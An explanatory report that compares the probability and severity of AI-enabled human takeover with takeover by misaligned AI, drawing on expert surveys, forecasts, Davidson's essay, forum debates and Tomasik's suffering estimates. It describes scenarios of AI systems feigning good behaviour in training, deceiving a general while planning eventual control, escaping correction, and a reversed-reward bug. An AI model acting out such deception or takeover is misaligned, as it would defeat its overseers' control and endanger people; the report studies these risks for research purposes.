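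The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 that measured political harm and mass death separately. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

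The experts thought a decline of democracy was more likely than mass death and would come sooner. But these estimates can't be used to compare human takeover with AI takeover, because people could cause the mass death by using AI as a weapon, and an authoritarian country can become democratic again. When they did not assume rapid progress, the same experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two.

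Boaz Barak, who described the five worlds with Aaronson, guesses that if AI goes badly, the most likely explanation is a "hot mess", in which many failures combine and nobody can point to a single event. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he also lists misuse, misaligned AI, a small group seizing power and a global shift towards authoritarian states. Concentration of power particularly concerns him. He thinks secret scheming by AI is less likely than some fear, because when current models fail, they mostly fail at the task they were given and don't covertly pursue unrelated goals. If Barak is right, comparing human takeover with AI takeover leaves out the most likely kind of catastrophe.

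### The pairs together

The next table lists cases in which the same person or group judged how likely both kinds of catastrophe are. For Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, each column is the sum of the medians for extinction and for very low well-being, so the totals are approximate.

| Who judged, and what | Through people using AI | Through AI itself | Likelier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke and colleagues' respondents, 2020: share of AI catastrophes | War and misuse: about 30% | Misaligned AI: about 45% | AI, 1.5 times |
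| Samotsvety, 2022: share of AI catastrophes | At most a fifth | About four fifths | AI, at least 4 times |
| Wildeford, 2023: the world in 2100 | Dictatorship: 4% | Rule or extinction by rogue AI: 10% | AI, 2.5 times |
| Christiano, 2023: lasting damage | Permanent dystopia: at most 15% | Takeover: 22% | AI, at least 1.5 times |
| Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned group, 2023: by 2100 | 2.5% | 16% | AI, 6 times |
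| Rosenberg and colleagues' skeptics, 2023: by 2100 | 4% | 2.5% | People, 1.6 times |
| Metaculus, 2025: by 2050 | AI-Dystopia: 24.7% | Paperclipalypse: 16.5% | People, 1.5 times |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, late 2025: by 2030 | Power centralization: 18% | Misaligned AI: about 17% | Nearly equal |

Estimates rate human-caused catastrophe as more likely than AI-caused catastrophe mostly when they include fairly mild outcomes in the human-caused category, as AI-Dystopia and the skeptics' 4% both do. Wildeford and Christiano counted only a single world dictatorship or a permanent dystopia, and both thought AI takeover was more likely. One explanation is that people can cause harm at any scale and smaller harms are more common, so a looser definition raises the human-caused estimate more than the AI-caused one.

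The estimates depend on who makes them as well as on the definitions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked two groups identical questions. One group thought AI was six times as dangerous as people, while the other thought people were somewhat more dangerous than AI, so the ratio between the columns differed tenfold depending only on who answered. Most of the others in the table who rated AI as more dangerous also came from communities that worry about misaligned AI.

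Estimates that consider lasting loss of power can still rank human-caused outcomes as more likely than AI-caused ones. In an online debate about humans gradually losing influence to AI, one participant gave about 40% to a future somewhere between gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The same person gave 20% to AI scheming against its developers, and about 10% to a resulting takeover once safety measures were in place. The table omits the 40% because that figure combines rulers taking power with a gradual loss of influence that no person directs.

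### When one takeover prevents the other

The risks in the two columns are not independent, and a forecaster cannot simply add them. In another online discussion, a participant argued that a successful AI-enabled coup would make a later AI takeover much less likely, because it would end the race to build stronger AI within that country, though not between countries. The coup would also be evidence of alignment, since AI systems capable of seizing a country would have handed it to the person who gave the orders.

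The participants disagreed about which futures a human takeover would replace. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover would be 20% without any human takeover, and people seize power in 10% of all futures. If those human takeovers are spread evenly across futures with and without an AI takeover, the chance of an AI takeover falls to 18% and the combined chance is 28%. If they all come from futures in which nobody would have taken over, the chance of an AI takeover stays at 20% and the combined chance is 30%. The participant who expected coups to reduce the later risk leaned towards the second view, on which almost every human takeover is an additional catastrophe.

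Some catastrophes could be classified as either human-caused or AI-caused. For example, an AI might help a general seize power and keep obeying for years because a human figurehead is useful in international politics, while making sure that it will eventually be in charge. The general believes this is a human takeover. A forecaster who agrees will give a higher estimate for human-caused catastrophe and a lower one for AI-caused catastrophe than a forecaster who classifies cases by who ends up in control, even if they both expect the same events.

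## Whether human or AI takeover would be worse

A less likely takeover can still be the greater danger if it leads to a worse future. Whether human or AI takeover would be worse depends on what kind of person or AI seizes power, and on whether the forecaster cares more about the average future or the worst ones.

### Davidson's argument

In 2025, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a person with absolute power might do more harm than an AI with the same power. Davidson first compares typical people with typical AI systems, then considers what changes once one of them has seized control.

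People fall far short of their own moral standards. Davidson thinks this is because selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous during human evolution, and because people still benefit from bad behaviour when they get away with it. AI developers, by contrast, can choose which behaviour to reward. A language model first learns from a huge body of human writing, some of it malicious, but developers then reward it for answers people rate as helpful, honest and harmless. They can also monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson finds the resulting models nicer, more patient and more honest than people.

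However, a takeover is evidence that something went wrong. People know roughly how much human values vary, but they know much less about the values of future AI, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people. As an invented example, suppose each person or AI has a score for how good a future they would create. Among people, 90% score 2 and 10% score −4, which averages 1.4. Among the AI systems that developers might build, 80% score 5 and 20% score −10, which gives a higher average of 2. But if only those with negative scores seize power, an AI takeover scores −10 and a human takeover scores −4.

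Davidson doubts that a takeover reveals this much about an AI's values. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on its corrigibility, its willingness to accept human control and correction. Developers might fail to make an AI corrigible but still give it decent values. In the example, if half of the AI systems that seize power have the same mix of values as AI systems in general, the average for an AI takeover rises to −4, the same as for a human takeover.

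Davidson expects the people who seize power to be self-obsessed and to have more of the dark traits than most people. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. Davidson concedes that many bad people behave badly to get ahead, so a ruler who already has everything might behave better.

Davidson also gives weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would probably avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. But a human ruler who followed an AI's advice would avoid them too, and one who took over using AI would have access to such advice. AI takeover therefore has this advantage only over human rulers who ignore AI advice.

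The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from today's models. Davidson expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as programming and games, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might waste much of the future, though Davidson thinks it would still create a lot that people value. Developers could reduce the problem by training a programming AI in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how it treats them. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

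### Whether good behaviour would survive a takeover

Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew many replies on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some readers admitted that they had given the question little thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that it had been a common topic there, and recalled that various forum members had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Kokotajlo agreed, with significant uncertainty, for the reasons Davidson gave. One person's memory of informal discussions doesn't show how many people held the view or how carefully they had examined it.

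Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Hubinger guessed that alignment would be easy enough if developers trained models only on text and a little on human ratings. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding models for results, as OpenAI had already done with o1. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects only the chance of a takeover. Hubinger replied that it also affects the severity, because it determines how bad the AI's values are when it takes over.

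Another commenter objected that developers can't use training to distinguish an AI with good values from one that is waiting to act on bad ones. A sufficiently capable AI would behave as well as possible during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps people from interfering. If so, the good behaviour of current models is no evidence about the values of an AI strong enough to seize power. Davidson's reply to this kind of worry is that developers might use systems they can still understand to monitor stronger ones. Nobody has shown that this works for AI much more capable than people.

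Commenters also debated Davidson's claim that AI systems will care about things people can recognise. One commenter noted that neural networks have often learned goals their trainers did not intend, such as a network that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. A second commenter pointed out that an AI can ignore what its trainers wanted and still care about things that are natural to express in human terms. The first commenter agreed, since people can easily describe a goal such as identifying rulers, and said that the expectation of stranger goals in more complex systems was only an intuition.

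### What an unconstrained ruler would do

Human takeover may be less severe than AI takeover, partly because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if a tyrant only wants to see them cower. A sceptic on the forum replied that past conquerors needed subjects and allies, so history doesn't show how they would have behaved without that need. A Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might kill more than 95% of humanity, and AI companions might satisfy him as well as human ones.

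Even then, some people would survive, and their descendants might see better times, since a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. But a ruler with superintelligent advisers would presumably ask them how to prevent rebellion and avoid death. Recovery is therefore most likely under rulers who fail to entrench themselves. There is little hope of it under permanent rule, the case that matters most for a worse-than-extinction outcome.

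One commenter predicted that life under a dictator would be terrible in places the dictator watches, worse than average in places within easy reach, and perhaps fairly pleasant in distant galaxies, because power-seekers seldom have strong preferences about places they will never see. Another replied that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would seize distant matter and energy rather than leave them to free people. The first commenter's prediction fits a sadist who wants to watch people suffer more than it fits a fanatic who wants the whole universe to conform.

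Who takes over also depends on how they got the AI. If a company guards its systems poorly, control is likely to go to people able and willing to steal from a large company or a government. One commenter thought a typical takeover by such people would be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, control would more often go to people already running the company or the country, and human takeover might then be less bad than AI takeover.

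### Averages and worst cases

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which takeover is worse. The next table uses invented numbers, with a good future valued at 1, an empty one at 0, and one of vast suffering at −X.

| Future after the takeover | Value | If a human takes over | If AI takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good on the whole | 1 | 70% | 10% |
| Humanity dies out, or little of value remains | 0 | 28% | 89.8% |
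| Vast suffering | −X | 2% | 0.2% |

If X is 10, human takeover has an average value of 0.5 and AI takeover 0.08, so human takeover is clearly better. If X is 100, the averages are −1.3 and −0.1, so AI takeover is less bad. The two are equal when X is about 33. In each case the worst future is ten times as likely under a human ruler, but whether that makes human takeover worse depends on how heavily a moral view counts suffering. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the worst futures could therefore accept Kokotajlo's judgement about averages and still fear human rulers more.

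The comparison also depends on the 0.2%. If misaligned AI caused vast suffering as often as human rulers did, human takeover would be better in this example whatever the value of X.

### Why most misaligned AI would be indifferent

Most goals an AI could have do not concern suffering. The standard example of a misaligned AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone because people are in its way or contain useful atoms, but it would gain nothing by making them suffer. DiGiovanni concludes that most alignment failures are unlikely to produce an AI with the goal of increasing suffering. A human ruler's goals, by contrast, nearly always involve other people.

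Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, held a similar view. In a 2011 interview quoted in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, the interviewer asked him about the chance that badly made AI would have "negative" consequences (human extinction) or "extremely negative" ones (human suffering). Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently. His reasoning applies to people alive at the time of the takeover, but not to digital minds that the machine might create later.

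An AI takeover also might not kill everyone. Christiano estimates a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which implies that about half of takeovers would not kill most people. How the survivors would live depends on the AI's goals, which nobody can predict.

Sotala and Gloor nevertheless argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in probability as well as severity. Since most AI goals are indifferent to suffering, this could be true only if AI systems would fairly often cause suffering anyway or if much of the danger comes from people. Writers on s-risks have identified four main ways AI could cause suffering: as a means to some other goal, through conflict between AI systems, out of spite learned in training, and through near misses in alignment.

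An AI that cares only about paperclips might still cause suffering as a means of making them, since it would need workers and scientific knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay begun in 2014, Brian Tomasik suggests that it might run detailed simulations of brains and ecosystems, because the behaviour of some complex systems can only be predicted by simulating them. If simulated animals can suffer, the AI would have no reason to spare them. Tomasik also sees limits to this suffering. An exact simulation of a planet would probably need a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds that precisely. Paperclip factories, once built, might run on simple fixed processes without hunger, predators or accidents.

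Two AI systems with different goals might threaten or fight each other, and one might create suffering because the other wants to prevent it. Such a conflict would leave both worse off, so both have a reason to avoid it. But DiGiovanni points out that the same is true of human wars, which rational leaders sometimes start anyway. This risk requires at least two powerful agents, so it matters less if a single AI controls everything.

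Training could favour spite, a desire to harm others, much as evolution did in humans. An AI might also copy vengeful behaviour from human writing. DiGiovanni gives a mild example from 2023, when the Bing chatbot imitated vengeful tendencies.

**Near misses.** An alignment attempt that almost succeeds is the only one of the four exceptions with a published probability.

### How likely the reverse of human values is

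The extreme near miss is an AI that pursues the exact opposite of what people value. In theory, a programming mistake as small as turning a plus sign into a minus sign could cause this. OpenAI made such a mistake while training a language model on human ratings. Reversing the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model's output close to natural language. The model therefore wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which was the kind people had rated worst.

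In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, Kokotajlo considered whether the same thing could happen to an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe worse than extinction. Kokotajlo first estimated the probability at about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. After another participant argued that developers would notice the mistake and switch the system off, as OpenAI did, Kokotajlo lowered the estimate to about 1 in 30,000. With the same margin, the range is 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,000.

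The other participant gave a probability of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Most such errors stop a system from learning, and an AI needs time to learn to deceive its developers. They were reluctant to go lower mainly because very small probabilities are hard to judge. Kokotajlo replied that there were more concrete reasons for concern, since a major company had already made the mistake with an important system, and developers might be careless or an AI might learn faster than expected.

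Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of the catastrophe includes the chance that anyone makes the mistake, while the other participant's assumes that somebody has made it. Neither is conditional on an AI takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimated, Kokotajlo's figure implies that about 1 in 6,600 AI takeovers would be of this kind.

The illustrative chance of permanent rule by a malevolent person, 1 in 3,500, is almost nine times Kokotajlo's figure for an AI that works to create as much suffering as possible. But most malevolent rulers would cause far less suffering than such an AI. If one in nine permanent malevolent rulers built something equally terrible, the two dangers would be about equally likely.

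In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik explains why even a tiny probability of an AI with reversed values could matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and such an AI would create the maximum. Reversal would then be the larger source of expected suffering if its probability were above one in a million. Even the low end of Kokotajlo's range is more than three times that threshold. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and the millionth is only an illustration.

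Milder near misses are probably more likely. Tomasik imagines that people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds and it gets the design slightly wrong, so that the minds live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each would suffer much less than a victim of deliberate torture, but there could be astronomically many of them. This could happen only if somebody asked for vast numbers of new minds.

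Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses cause more suffering overall than other outcomes. An AI that understands human values fairly well might avoid the worst agony, whereas an indifferent one would simulate it whenever that was useful. Many near misses might also distort the AI's idea of a mind so badly that it creates few beings able to suffer. Tomasik thinks basic instincts will probably prevent the very worst changes in people's values, although other changes could still be quite bad. An AI with a reversed goal would have no such instincts.

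### Tomasik's tally of suffering

Tomasik has also compared the total suffering that might result from a "rogue" AI and from a "human-inspired" AI that carries out human values. Tomasik calls the scores below made up. They are in arbitrary units, and negative numbers represent suffering.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers and internal processes that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
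| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Bizarre projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | – |
| Discovering ways to enlarge the universe or make it last longer | −100 | −70 |
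| Discovering new ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The difference of 18 points is tiny beside Tomasik's "huge error bars", so the totals don't show which takeover would be worse. He reasons that human empathy would make experiments less painful, but that people would also want many more conscious beings than a paperclip-making AI would, and a few of those beings could lead horrific lives. Deliberate cruelty contributes only 15 points, less than a tenth of the human total.

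The right-hand column describes human values in general, so it probably understates the danger from a human takeover. If a ruler never used new ways to reduce suffering, the +50 would disappear and the total would be −278. If sadists were also nine times as common among rulers as in the public, as in the earlier illustration, and the suffering they caused rose in proportion, the −15 would become −135 and the total −398. That is nearly twice the score for rogue AI, though it still rests on Tomasik's invented inputs. An autocrat with no interest in simulated worlds could score much better.

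### What alignment changes

If human rulers could cause as much suffering as misaligned AI, making AI obedient doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. This partly supports DiGiovanni's claim that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. An obedient AI might also help well-meaning people spread life across the galaxy without preventing the suffering in it. And partial progress on alignment could turn an indifferent AI into a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that could cause more suffering.

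Tomasik pictures the near-miss risk as a curve that rises to a peak and then falls as alignment improves. The risk would be almost zero with no alignment research, because the AI's goals would have nothing to do with people, and zero with perfect alignment. More research therefore raises this risk before the peak and lowers it afterwards, and nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on. The curve leaves out every other kind of suffering, including the kinds that alignment would reduce.

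A third possibility, besides human misuse and uncontrolled misaligned AI, is uncontrolled AI that is aligned with flawed values. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* treats this as a separate case, in which no person has seized power and the AI does roughly what its society considers right, but makes that society's moral mistakes permanent. For example, an AI could take over and treat digital minds the way people now treat farm animals. Davidson's comparison of a bad ruler with a bad AI leaves little room for this case.

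DiGiovanni thinks research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflict with each other is arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than alignment work, and this research receives less attention. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) proposes a similar "fail-safe" approach, on the grounds that avoiding very bad outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

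Under Tomasik's scoring, the choice of an AI's goal could matter a lot even after humans lose control of it. The largest item for a rogue AI, −100, comes from the possibility that it finds a way to enlarge the universe. An AI whose goal was to eliminate something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe, and Tomasik guesses that the item would then become +50. This would raise the total for rogue AI from −210 to −60.
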